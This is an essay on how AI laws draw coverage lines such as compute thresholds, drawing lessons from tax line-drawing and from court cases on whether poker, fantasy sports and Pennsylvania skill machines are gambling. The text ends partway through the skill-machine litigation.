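# Drawing legal category boundaries for AI systems: lessons from gambling and derivatives law

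## Why lines through a continuum are hard to draw and easy to avoid

AI laws cover only some AI products, so each law has to define which ones. Lawmakers have based these definitions on a product's purpose, its capabilities, and the amount of computation used to make it. All three vary by degree, but most legal duties, such as filing a safety report, either apply to a company or don't.

Suppose two companies each train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with the same methods and much the same text. Engineers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The first company uses 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the second uses 1.01 × 10^25, about 2 percent more. Users would probably never notice a difference between the two models. But the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model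 trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in a class with extra safety duties, so only the second company must give regulators risk assessments and incident reports.

Gambling law and derivatives law have had trouble drawing and enforcing such lines for over a century. Courts have had to decide whether a card game that mixes skill with luck is gambling, and whether a contract on the future price of wheat is commerce or a bet. Firms have designed games and contracts to fall on the side they preferred. Much of the litigation concerns boundary cases, which are products that meet some of a legal category's criteria but not others. In AI law, the usual goal is to avoid becoming a covered system, meaning an AI system, model or developer that falls within a law's scope.

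### Vague terms

Part of the difficulty is vagueness in language. A term is vague if it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "tall": a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again won't help. Vagueness differs from ambiguity, which is having two or more meanings. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean somebody's offspring of any age or a young person, and a speaker can clear this up by explaining which she meant. But "child" in the sense of a young person is still vague, because it has no sharp upper age, and she can't make it literally mean "under eighteen" just by intending it. She can adopt eighteen as a cut-off for some purpose, and nobody will then expect her to prove that people change on that birthday.

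Legislators do this all the time. An age of majority is an edge that somebody chose, and so is 10^25 FLOP.

Vague terms in legislation are open to the sorites paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives a version about car tires. A new tire is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber cannot turn a tire that isn't bald into one that is. Repeating that step leads to the conclusion that no tire ever goes bald, so nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tires. The same argument applies to the EU's term "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A wide range of tasks is still wide with one task fewer, so by this reasoning even a program that only transcribes speech is general-purpose.

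Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. Some hold that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it lies, while others hold that there is no fact to know in borderline cases. In law, if there is always a right answer, a judge in a borderline case can at least try to find it. Otherwise the judge has to choose, and the losing side learns of a duty it did not determinately have when it acted.

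A court must rule even on a borderline case. In the English case of *Garner v Burr* (1951), Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it down a road behind his tractor, and the law prohibited the use of a "vehicle" without pneumatic tires. The magistrates acquitted Burr, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed them. The Lord Chief Justice reasoned that Parliament had passed the law partly to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage a road whatever they carry. The dictionary meaning of "vehicle" did not settle the case, so the judges had to ask what the law was for, and how far they could stretch a criminal statute against someone who might reasonably have read it differently.

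### Rules, standards and bad fits

A legislature that wants to leave less to judges can write a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before people act. A court or regulator decides what a standard, such as a ban on careless driving, requires when applying it to what somebody has done. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to choose the right limit in advance. Standards take more work to follow and enforce, because each driver has to guess what a court would think and each court has to decide afresh. Rules therefore tend to work better where the same situation comes up very often.

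The largest AI models are hard to place in this scheme. Few companies can afford to train them, so a rule would decide few cases, which favors a standard. But a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will want to know beforehand what legal duties it will bring, which favors a rule.

Rules fit some cases badly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, described rules as generalizations that officials follow even where the generalization fails. The purpose of a minimum driving age of sixteen is to have only responsible drivers, but age is only a rough guide to responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. An official who let the careful fifteen-year-olds drive would be treating the age limit as a rule of thumb, and on Schauer's account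 a rule exists only to the extent that officials resist doing this.

Over-inclusive rules are easier to repair than under-inclusive ones. A restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign can easily let in a well-behaved guide dog. Reading the same sign to exclude bears and pigs looks more like making a new rule, and Schauer pointed out that a judge or police officer may lack the authority to do that. He added that this impression depends on which official mistakes one thinks are worse. A firm that redesigns its product to escape a law ends up where the law is under-inclusive, which is the gap officials have more trouble closing.

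In the driving example, age is a proxy, a measurable feature that a rule uses in place of the harm or property lawmakers care about. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a proxy for what the model could help people do, which is what worries regulators. A compute limit will catch a huge model that is harmless and miss a smaller one trained on dangerous material. Lawmakers can reduce these errors by adding conditions and exceptions. Kaplow stressed that how detailed a law is and when it gets its content are separate questions, so a rule can be as detailed as its drafters like. But added detail creates its own problems when people can adjust to each condition.

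### Moving to the cheaper side

The best analysis of the problem comes from tax law, because taxpayers can often change their legal category with little more than paperwork, while a fifteen-year-old cannot become sixteen that way.

Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, argued that seemingly unrelated tax disputes share one structure. The law taxes two endpoints differently, such as ordinary shares and short-term loans, and a continuous range of transactions lies between them. Wherever officials draw the line, the transactions just on either side are close substitutes, so taxpayers move to the side with the lower tax.

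Investment bankers quickly found a way around the Treasury's attempt to define the line between debt and equity. Companies can deduct the interest they pay on debt but not the dividends they pay on shares, so they prefer their securities to count as debt. In 1969 Congress authorized the Treasury to define the distinction in regulations. The Treasury proposed regulations eleven years later, and bankers soon designed a security that counted as debt under them but that, in Weisbach's judgment, no court would have called debt under the old law. Even the Treasury agreed that it wasn't debt, and withdrew the regulations before they took effect.

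The line between corporations and partnerships improved over time. Corporations paid an extra layer of tax, and for a long time officials identified them by four factors, including centralized management and unlimited life. Lawyers learned to avoid the tax by adjusting a firm's structure one factor at a time. The limited liability company, a newer kind of firm, gave its owners most of the advantages of a corporation while the tax authorities treated it as a partnership. In the 1990s the Treasury dropped the factors and, roughly speaking, asked only whether the public could trade the firm's shares. That line is harder to avoid because a company that needs outside investors can't easily do without a stock listing.

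Weisbach advised judging lines by their efficiency, which in practice often means putting them where few people will rearrange their affairs to cross them. In a follow-up paper, *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*, Weisbach (2000) added that a new product should usually get the same treatment as its closest substitutes. He acknowledged that the new line could still be avoided. Multinational firms soon found that they could be treated as corporations abroad and partnerships at home, and the Treasury had to act against that too.

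Strategic redesign means changing a product so that it falls outside a legal category but still serves much the same use. Makers of gaming machines in Pennsylvania did this by adding a test of skill to a game that plays much like a slot machine. Victor Fleischer, a law professor, studied the wider practice as regulatory arbitrage, which he described as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment (abstract printed in TaxProf Blog, 2010).

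Several constraints keep firms from avoiding rules more often. The summary of CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) lists the legal, professional, ethical and political constraints that Fleischer identified, along with transaction costs. For instance, a court may look through a sham, or the altered deal may cost more to run than it saves. Lawyers have reputations to protect, and a firm that flaunts its loophole gives legislators a reason to close it. These constraints do little to stop a developer from training a slightly smaller model, because it only has to change a number in its plan and needs no sham or contrived contract.

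### Definitions of AI

Casey and Lemley (2020) argued in *You Might Be a Robot* that legislators were wasting their time looking for the right definition of robots or AI, because the technology is so varied and changes so fast that even a careful definition will soon be too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. They criticized a California law on "bots", S.B. 1001, which covers automated online accounts where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". They warned that ordinary smartphone software might make its owner a bot under this definition. *I Smell a Bot*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, calls the same definition comparatively narrow, because it depends on how an account behaves and not on the software behind it. Both views are defensible. The law covers only accounts, but "substantially all" is vague, and someone who lets her phone write most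 of her posts is a borderline case.

Casey and Lemley suggest that laws regulate behavior rather than things, or "verbs, not nouns." A ban on deceiving voters, for example, can apply to whoever does the deceiving, by whatever means. Where the law must tell robots from people, they would have courts do it case by case. If there has to be a definition, they think regulators should write it and expect to replace it soon.

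Regulating actions rather than categories of things works well for harms that a court can examine after they happen. It works less well when a law requires precautions before a product's release, because people need to know in advance who must take them. Leaving definitions to regulators has become harder in the United States. Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining Technologies of Our Time*, a handbook for legislative staff, that Congress must now get definitions right by itself, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. This slightly overstates the change. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, but it can no longer leave a term unclear and trust the agency to fill in the meaning.

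Lawmakers have kept defining nouns anyway. Adams and colleagues trace nearly all legal definitions of AI to four ancestors. A 2018 US defense act has five overlapping formulations, which mix techniques such as machine learning with behavior such as acting rationally. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, based its 2019 definition on what a system can do and how autonomously it does it. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill from the same year, defines systems by their role in decisions, whatever technology they use. The fourth is the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the OECD had to revise its definition to make sure it covered such programs. The definition based on decisions needed no update, which is some evidence for Casey and Lemley's view.

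These definitions settle what counts as AI. Who bears the heavier duties usually depends on something narrower:

- **Purpose.** Much of the EU AI Act turns on intended purpose, the use for which a provider says its system is meant.
- **Capability.** A capability threshold is a legal trigger set by what a model can do, as shown by tests. It comes closest to what regulators fear, and it is only as good as the tests.
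- **Training compute.** A developer can estimate its FLOP before training starts and count them afterwards.
- **Size of the developer.** Lawmakers can look at a company's revenue or its number of users. Adams and colleagues compare compute thresholds to the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out platforms with 45 million monthly users, and describe compute thresholds as a way to capture particular large companies.

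Export controls on AI chips add a further trigger, the performance of the hardware. These controls limit speed, measured in FLOP per second, while rules about models usually limit the total number of operations, measured in FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations, but ten thousand such chips, running perfectly, could do it in under twelve days.

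Whatever triggers a legal rule, the rule must apply to some object, and in AI law the boundary between a model and a system is itself hard to draw. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of which define the model only by its relation to the system. They propose that a model consists of its architecture (the layout of the network) and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a system is a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By this definition, ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5.

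The difference between a model and a system determines who has to do what. A chatbot may refuse dangerous requests because its developer trained the model to refuse, or because a separate filter blocks them. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, a business customer who removes the filter has changed the system but not the model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, but these did not address any personal data that may already have been embedded in the model's parameters.

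Firms can also use the boundary to defend themselves. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, responded to privacy complaints by arguing that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces. It could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the definition affected the outcome.

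### How much avoidance a sharp line causes

Some made-up round numbers help here. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute is worth 100 million dollars to a developer, and that complying with a law costs 10 million dollars for any model at or above a threshold. A developer had planned to use *x* times the threshold. It can go ahead and comply, or it can cut the run to just under the line. Cutting costs it 100 million × log10(*x*) in lost value and saves it 10 million, so it gains by cutting whenever

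log10(*x*) < 0.1, that is, *x* < 10^0.1 ≈ 1.26.

A developer that planned a run above the threshold, but no more than about 1.26 times its size, does better by cutting the run to just under the threshold. At 1.2 times the threshold, for example, cutting loses 7.9 million dollars of value and saves 10 million. At 1.5 times, cutting would lose 17.6 million, so the developer complies.

Economists call a jump of this kind a notch. Slemrod's *Buenas notches* (2013) uses the word for tax rules under which a small change in behavior causes a sudden change in the amount owed. In a discussion of that paper, Shaviro (2010) imagined a 10 percent income tax that applies only to people who earn 100,000 dollars or more, but applies to all their income. A person whose income rises by one cent, from 99,999.99 to 100,000 dollars, would owe 10,000 dollars more in tax.

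In the AI example the range of avoiders reaches up to 10^(*c*/*v*) times the threshold, where *c* is the cost of compliance and *v* is the value of a tenfold increase in compute. With *v* fixed at 100 million dollars, it grows fast:

| Cost of compliance | Developers gain by staying under if they planned up to |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.02 times the threshold |
| $10 million | 1.26 times |
| $30 million | 2.0 times |
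| $100 million | 10 times |

The more a law costs to comply with, the more companies will cut their compute to stay below the line, so the law will cover fewer of the models it was written for. Fewer companies will do this when extra compute is worth more to them. If tenfold compute is worth a billion dollars to the richest companies, a compliance cost of $10 million would lead only those less than about 2 percent above the line to cut back.

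The figure of 1.26 is probably too low, because a smaller run also saves money on compute. Suppose that compute has a constant price and that the developer had planned the most profitable run size. With the numbers above, it would be spending about 43 million dollars on compute, and cutting the run from *x* times the threshold down to the threshold would cost it, in millions of dollars, a net 43.4 × (ln *x* − 1 + 1/*x*). That stays below 10 until *x* reaches about 2.15, so some developers would cut their runs by more than half. The net loss is this small because the last operations the developer planned to buy were worth barely more than their price.

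Lawmakers can also remove the notch. Fox and Goldin (2020) argue in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that tax law could often replace a sharp line with a scale on which small changes in circumstances bring small changes in treatment. Suppose the cost of the duties rises from nothing at the threshold to 10 million dollars at ten times the threshold, by equal amounts for equal percentage increases in compute. The developer at 1.2 times the threshold now pays 0.8 million dollars and would have to give up 7.9 million dollars of value to avoid it. In the simple version of the example, nobody gains by cutting compute. In the version where compute has a price, some developers still trim their runs, but none by more than about 10 percent.

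The duties have to rise gradually, however. If the full 10 million dollars falls due by 1.1 times the threshold, the cost rises faster than the value of the extra compute, and every developer that planned to use up to 1.26 times the threshold still stays under it. To prevent this, the scale has to extend to at least 1.26 times the threshold.

A tax can be any amount, so it is easy to raise gradually. Safety duties are harder to scale, since a developer either lets outside evaluators test its model or doesn't. A legislature could still phase them in, requiring a short report at one level of compute and outside testing at twice that level. If each step costs 5 million dollars, developers whose runs would otherwise fall between either threshold and 1.12 times that threshold will shrink them to stay just under it. On a logarithmic scale, these two ranges together are exactly as wide as the one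 range affected by a single sharp threshold. But in the simple version of the example, the largest cut any developer makes to its run falls from 21 percent to 11 percent.

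## Skill against chance: pinball, poker and fantasy sports

In American law, a game is traditionally gambling if players pay to take part, chance decides the result, and winners get a prize. Removing any one of these elements usually makes the game legal. A shop can raffle off a car if entry is free, and a chess club can charge an entry fee and pay the winner because chess involves almost no chance. Payments and prizes are fairly easy to identify, but chance is harder because most games mix it with skill.

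States use three main tests to decide how much chance makes a game gambling. Under the predominant factor test, a game is gambling only if chance, rather than skill, mostly determines the outcome. Under the material element test, which New York's criminal law has used since 1965, a game can be gambling even if skill matters more, as long as chance matters substantially. Under the strictest test, any chance is enough. Connecticut's statute, for example, covers risking money for a gain that depends "in whole or in part" on chance. According to an article in Chance, a statistics magazine, New York's criminal test could be read to cover every game, which would make it useless.

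Judges long applied the predominant factor test by impression, although it sounds precise. In 1903 a cigar company offered prizes for guessing how many cigars the US government would tax that November. People who knew the tobacco trade could presumably guess better. New York's highest court still called the contest a lottery, because chance was "the dominating element" and the company had left as little room as it could for knowledge and judgment.

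Poker is a boundary case. In *United States v. Dicristina*, the federal judge Jack Weinstein (2012) collected state rulings on whether it is a game of skill or chance. Appeals courts in North Carolina and Pennsylvania had found it to be a game of chance under the predominant factor test. A town court in South Carolina found it to be a game of skill, but convicted the players anyway because it wasn't clear that skill mattered under state law. Ohio's legislature avoided the question by listing poker in its definition of a game of chance.

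### Pinball

Players of early pinball machines did little more than launch the ball with a spring and watch it bounce down through the pins. New York City banned the game in the 1940s under Mayor Fiorello La Guardia. PhillyVoice (2015) attributes the bans of that period to suspicion that the mafia was using pinball for gambling.

Flippers, the small bats that players control with buttons, started to appear in the late 1940s, according to Untapped New York. Roger Sharpe, a magazine writer and expert player, described to the Dallas Observer how a skilled player can catch the ball on a raised flipper, hold it there and aim. Pinball had become much more a game of skill, but the ban still covered it.

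Los Angeles lifted its own ban in 1974. Mental Floss' *How Pearl Harbor Led to a War on Pinball* describes how New York followed. At a 1976 hearing, the game's supporters asked Sharpe to show the city council that pinball depended on skill. He said where the ball would go and then sent it there. The council voted 6–0 to end the ban.

A called shot is good evidence that a player can control the ball, because someone relying on luck would usually miss. But it doesn't show how much of an ordinary player's score comes from skill. The council could ignore that question because it was deciding whether to keep a ban, while a court applying the predominant factor test has to weigh skill against chance.

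### Poker in a warehouse

Lawrence DiCristina ran a poker club in the back room of a Staten Island warehouse. The club had two tables, usually opened twice a week, and took 5 percent of each pot. In 2012 a jury convicted him under the federal Illegal Gambling Business Act, after Judge Weinstein instructed it that running a poker business was illegal.

Weinstein then threw out the conviction. The Act lists examples of gambling, including slot machines, roulette and lotteries. Weinstein inferred from these examples that the Act covers only games in which chance predominates. He took "predominate" to mean accounting for more than 50 percent of the outcome, so he had to decide whether skill or chance accounts for more of the outcome in poker.

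The club played Texas Hold'em, in which each player gets two private cards and shares five face-up cards with the table. Players bet in four rounds. A player wins the pot by having the best hand at the end, or by betting in a way that makes everyone else fold. Weinstein cited an analysis of 103 million hands in which three quarters ended with a fold, before anybody compared cards. The government replied that players decide whether to fold based on cards dealt by chance.

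Randal Heeb, an economist who plays in national poker tournaments, testified for DiCristina. He had records of 415 million hands from the website PokerStars, and he used them in three ways:

1. He compared people who held the same cards. With a king and a nine of different suits, players who did better than the median on all their other hands lost 42 cents on average. The rest lost 97 cents.
2. He split the data randomly in two. From one part he built an index of skill, using 240 statistics about how people play. In the other part, players who scored higher on the index won more money.
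3. He simulated contests between players from the top and bottom halves of the index. At the $1/$2 tables, the better player was ahead 76 percent of the time after 240 hands, 90 percent after 881 and 95 percent after 1,399.

Heeb turned these percentages into a share for skill. Suppose that skill decides a fraction *s* of contests and chance decides the rest. The better player wins all the contests that skill decides and half of the others, so the better player's probability of winning is

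*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which gives *s* = 2*P* − 1.

Skill therefore accounts for more than half of the outcome once the better player wins more than 75 percent of the time. Over 240 hands, about eight hours of play, the better player wins 76 percent of the time, so skill accounts for 52 percent of the outcome.

David DeRosa, an econometrician who testified for the government, simulated 1,000 people who each flipped a coin 100,000 times. The ten luckiest appeared to win as steadily as Heeb's ten best poker players. Heeb answered that lucky coin flippers do no better than anyone else in a new round, while his poker winners kept winning. DeRosa also pointed out that most poker players lose money. Only 28 percent of players at the $5/$10 tables made a profit over the year, or 37 percent if the site's cut is added back. Weinstein didn't find this persuasive, since most people who enter chess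 tournaments lose money too.

DeRosa's best objection was that a player can leave after one hand, so the court should ask what decides one hand. Weinstein replied that an amateur can also beat an expert on a single hole of golf. He added that even within one hand, Heeb had shown that experts outplay amateurs who hold the same cards. This second answer is weak because comparing people with the same cards removes the luck of the deal, so it can show that skill matters but not that it matters more than the cards. Heeb had testified that the cards matter more in a single hand. JURIST's *Poker* (2012) describes the ruling as a break with most courts, because Weinstein used evidence about the long run to classify a single hand.

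### How long is a game?

Suppose that one player has an average edge over another of 0.05 standard deviations per hand. The standard deviation measures how widely the results of single hands scatter. After *n* hands, the better player's expected lead is 0.05*n*. The scatter has grown only to √*n*, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If the totals roughly follow a bell curve, the probability that the better player is ahead is

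*P* = Φ(0.05*n* / √*n*) = Φ(0.05√*n*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its average. The last column of the table applies Heeb's formula.

| Hands played | Better player is ahead | Skill's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 4% |
| 100 | 69% | 38% |
| 182 | 75% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 89% |

The cards, rules and players are the same in every row, yet under Weinstein's reading of "predominate", the game is one of chance for anyone who stops before the 182nd hand. The first row is only rough, since the results of single poker hands don't follow a bell curve, but the approximation is much better after hundreds of hands. The numbers are realistic, since working backwards from Heeb's simulations gives an edge of about 0.045.

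With that edge, the length of a visit to DiCristina's club matters a great deal. One customer testified that he came twice a week and usually stayed four or five hours. At 30 hands an hour, he played 120 to 150 hands a night, so skill's share was about 40 percent. Over two visits, it rises above 50 percent. He was therefore playing a game of chance if the unit of play is an evening, but a game of skill if it is a week. Weinstein counted repeat visits, which is reasonable, but he could find nothing in the statute that required it.

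On appeal, the Second Circuit reinstated the conviction in *United States v. DiCristina* (2013) and called the question of whether skill predominates in poker "inapposite". Under the Act, gambling "includes but is not limited to" the listed examples, which the court read as illustrations rather than a definition. That left three requirements: the business must violate state law, involve at least five people, and either run for more than 30 days or take in $2,000 in a single day. DiCristina's club met all three. Poker is gambling under New York's material element test, as Weinstein himself had acknowledged.

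The appeals judges also warned that Weinstein's approach would require a separate and unpredictable analysis of each game. Congress had drawn its line by the size of the business. In 1970 one congressman worried that a friendly poker game that ran past midnight would become a federal crime. A colleague reassured him by pointing to the duration and revenue requirements, and didn't argue that poker was a game of skill.

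### Fantasy sports

In daily fantasy sports, people pay an entry fee and pick a team of athletes within a salary cap. They score points based on how those athletes perform in real matches, and the highest scorers win prizes. In 2015 New York's attorney general told the two main companies, FanDuel and DraftKings, that they were running illegal gambling. The companies lobbied the legislature, which passed a law in 2016 declaring that the contests were games of skill.

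The legislature could not settle the matter alone, because New York's constitution has prohibited lotteries, bookmaking and "any other kind of gambling" since 1894, with exceptions that voters added later. Four people who had suffered from their own or someone else's gambling disorder challenged the law, and two lower courts ruled for them. The state's highest court heard the case twice, and Courthouse News reported that its membership changed between the hearings. In March 2022 the court upheld the law by four votes to three.

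In *White v. Cuomo*, Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote for the majority that the constitution bans games of chance and bets on contests in which the bettor takes no part. To identify games of chance, she used the "dominating element" test from the cigar case. She rejected the material element test because the legislature had adopted it about 70 years after the constitutional ban. She cited evidence that skilled players' teams beat randomly generated teams more than 80 percent of the time.

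That evidence is weaker than it sounds. People who enter fantasy contests don't expect to play against random teams, and a person who studies horses would also beat one who bets at random. But the challengers had to prove the law unconstitutional beyond a reasonable doubt, and they offered no statistics of their own.

DiFiore also held that the contests were not bets, because the players compete in their own game of choosing teams. She relied on an 1897 case about owners who paid to enter their horses in races for fixed prizes, and the 2016 law requires operators to announce fixed prizes in advance. This requirement may not change much in practice, because an operator that can forecast how many people will enter can set a prize beforehand and still pay it out of the entry fees.

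Judge Rowan Wilson, in dissent, answered that fantasy players' skill is only skill in betting. A golfer in a tournament affects the result, but a fantasy player does not influence how the athletes perform. The state agreed that a bet on one athlete's touchdowns would be gambling, and Wilson saw no reason why combining several such bets should change that. Both sides agreed that players use knowledge to choose athletes and cannot control them, but they disagreed about whether the court should look at the contest of choosing athletes or the sport itself. Measuring skill could not have resolved that disagreement.

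Wilson also thought that the constitutional ban had never depended on skill. Stock traders bet on events outside their control, and he cited research that active traders tend to do worse than the market, yet New Yorkers in 1894 didn't think of trading as gambling. He would have followed this common understanding, under which betting on sports is gambling. DiFiore objected that this gave courts no standard to apply to the next product. But Wilson had some good historical evidence that delegates in 1894 expected gambling businesses to design around the ban. One said that if they banned only bookmaking and betting pools, gamblers would have another device within three months, so the delegates added "any other kind of gambling".

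The gambling law scholar I. Nelson Rose wrote in *New York Court Changes Definition of Gambling* that the ruling brought the state into line with almost every other. But the change applies only to the constitution. DiFiore left the material element test in the criminal law, so New York now has two tests for chance.

### A scale from luck to skill

Getty, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Luck and the Law*, used two seasons of FanDuel's records to measure how much skill matters in fantasy sports. FanDuel paid for part of the study but had no editorial control. The authors compared each player's win rate in the first half of a season with the same player's win rate in the second. In a game of pure luck, a good first half predicts nothing about the second. In a game of skill, the same people keep winning. Their measure is

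*R*\* = 1 − *B*/*A*,

where *A* is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of players' records over the whole season, and *B* is the variance of the differences between their two halves, both suitably scaled. *R*\* is 0 for pure luck and 1 for pure skill. It is roughly the share of the spread in season records that comes from lasting differences between players.

Simulated coin flippers scored about zero. Of the four fantasy sports, basketball scored highest on skill and hockey lowest. Each fantasy sport scored close to the real one, except for football. Professional football scored surprisingly high on skill, which the authors couldn't explain. *Ludometrics (2018)* describes a simpler method by Michael Mauboussin, which compares the spread of teams' win rates with the spread coin flips would produce. This method also places professional hockey toward luck and basketball toward skill.

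*R*\* has the same problem as Heeb's figures, because it rises with the number of games. If half of all players win 60 percent of their games and the other half win 40 percent, the paper's formula gives an expected *R*\* of about *n*/(*n* + 24) after *n* games each, which reaches one half at 24 games. In FanDuel's data, *R*\* reached one half after about 5 games in basketball and 40 in hockey.

Heeb's formula gives a different answer for these imaginary players. After six games, a 60 percent player has a better record than a 40 percent player more than 75 percent of the time, counting ties as half. So skill predominates after six games by one reasonable measure and after 24 by another.

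Placing fantasy sports on the scale also requires deciding whose games to count. Professional teams play a fixed season, but most FanDuel customers play only a few games. Getty and colleagues used an average that gives these customers less weight, which raises the number of games and moves the result toward skill. The 90 percent of customers who played least won 48 percent of the time, while the few who played most won 61 percent. A legislature worried about casual players might care more about the first group.

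Even if lawmakers fixed the measure, the cutoff and the unit of play, *R*\* could not settle the dispute between DiFiore and Wilson. It uses only wins and losses, so it cannot distinguish influencing a result from predicting it well. Bettors who kept winning by studying horses would raise the score for horse betting, yet New York had to amend its constitution in 1939 before its racetracks could offer that betting.

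## Pennsylvania's skill machines

Skill is part of poker itself, but in Pennsylvania the company Pace-O-Matic added it to a gaming machine to satisfy the courts. The machine looks and plays like a slot machine, with an attached memory game that a skilled player can win. Several judges ruled that this made it a game of skill. By 2026 Pennsylvania had an estimated 70,000 skill machines in places such as bars, gas stations and laundromats. That June, the state's Supreme Court ruled against them in *In re: Three Pennsylvania Skill Amusement Devices*, in an opinion by Justice David Wecht (2026).

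### A test for poker machines

Pennsylvania's Crimes Code makes it an offense to set up a "slot machine or any device to be used for gambling purposes" but defines neither term, so judges had to. The state's Supreme Court did so in 1983 in *Commonwealth v. Two Electronic Poker Game Machines*, a case about a machine called the Electro-Sport that simulated five-card draw poker.

Earlier courts had counted a machine as a gambling device only if it had no other possible use. The Supreme Court thought this standard useless, because people can play almost any machine purely for fun, and asked instead whether the machine had all three elements of gambling. The lower court had also required that chance alone decide the result. The Supreme Court rejected this requirement because nearly every game involves some luck, and adopted the predominant factor test.

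Electro-Sport players who knew the odds did better than those who didn't. But the machine dealt the cards at random and left out the bluffing, raising and folding that good poker players rely on. "Skill can improve the outcome in Electro-Sport; it cannot determine it," the court wrote, classifying the machine as a gambling device. A designer could infer from that sentence that a machine might be legal if it gave skilled players some way to determine the outcome.

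### Follow Me

Pace-O-Matic's machine has three video reels. A player bets between 8 cents and $4, spins, and tries to line up three matching symbols in any direction, as in tic-tac-toe. The player may turn one symbol "wild" to complete a line, but by then chance has already determined whether a winning line is possible. The player can preview the next spin before betting on it, but can't change it.

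The skill element is a game called "Follow Me", which the player can try after any spin that pays less than 105 percent of the bet. Colored dots on a three-by-three grid flash in a random order, and the player has to repeat the sequence. Each of the 25 rounds adds one dot to the sequence. Anyone who completes the last round gets 105 percent of the original bet.

A player who wins the memory game after a $4 bet gets back 105 percent, or $4.20, for a gain of 20 cents. The state's lawyers said the memory game takes about 12 minutes, partly because of pauses of about 14 seconds in which nothing happens. At that pace, a player earns one dollar an hour on $4 bets and about two cents an hour on the minimum bet. The machine also pays out only whole dollars, so someone who starts with $4 and loses every spin has to win the memory game five times before cashing out one extra dollar.

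Winning is hard as well as slow. The player has to repeat 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 dots over 25 rounds. If one mistake ends the game and mistakes are random, a player who gets each dot right 99 percent of the time will finish about 4 games in 100.

The state argued that Pace-O-Matic designed the feature for players to ignore, concluding in its brief that "'Follow Me' isn't there for the players; it's there for the lawyers." The general instructions didn't mention the feature, and players could reach it only through an unexplained prompt, "Touch Here to Follow Me", which appeared for a few seconds after a losing spin. By the time the prompt appeared, players could already spin again.

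The bar and the vending company in the case, which had the same lawyers as Pace-O-Matic, didn't dispute how the feature worked. They denied that it was tedious, noting that people have been buying Simon, a similar electronic game, for nearly fifty years. They also pointed out that the trial court had found the state's experts biased, and that the state had no adequate evidence of how people normally used the machine.

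The machines' profits are some evidence about that. Follow Me pays one dollar an hour on losing spins, but a player who never failed at it would also keep the money from winning spins. Suppose one spin in five pays 4.5 times the bet and the others pay nothing, so ordinary players get back 90 cents of each dollar they bet. Someone who bets $4 every time and always completes Follow Me makes $14 on the winning spin and a total of 80 cents on the four losing ones. That is $14.80 in about 48 minutes, or $18.50 an hour, at the machine owner's expense.

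A machine can therefore make money only if such players are rare. If players complete Follow Me after a fraction *f* of losing spins, this imaginary machine pays back, for each dollar bet,

0.90 + 0.8 × 1.05 × *f*,

which passes one dollar when *f* reaches about 12 percent. Real machines have different odds, but every profitable one has some such ceiling. Spotlight PA (2026) quoted the head of a tavern trade association, who had heard of single machines making from a few hundred to thousands of dollars a month. Players can't have been completing the memory game very often.

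### A player who could always win

Pace-O-Matic tested its argument in court before most of the machines existed. In 2014 the company gave a machine to the State Police to examine, and the two sides agreed to let a court in Beaver County decide whether it was legal. The court ruled that skill predominated, and the state didn't appeal. The ruling didn't bind other courts, but Pace-O-Matic and its partners used it to reassure customers. The company also promised to cover bars and clubs against claims that the machines were illegal, and sales grew rapidly.

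In December 2019, liquor enforcement agents seized three skill machines, $525 in cash and seven receipts from a sports bar in Dauphin County. The case is named after these items. The bar and its supplier asked a court to order their return. Witnesses on both sides agreed that a patient and skillful player could win at least 105 percent of the bet on every play. The trial court accepted that the reels were mostly a matter of chance but treated the possibility of always winning as decisive. It reasoned that a bar can't control how its customers play, so the answer had to depend "solely on the machines themselves".

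Commonwealth Court, the appeals court that heard both disputes over the machines, agreed in 2023. The judges thought the Follow Me game eliminated chance, because it appeared after every play that paid less than 105 percent and a good enough player could win it every time.

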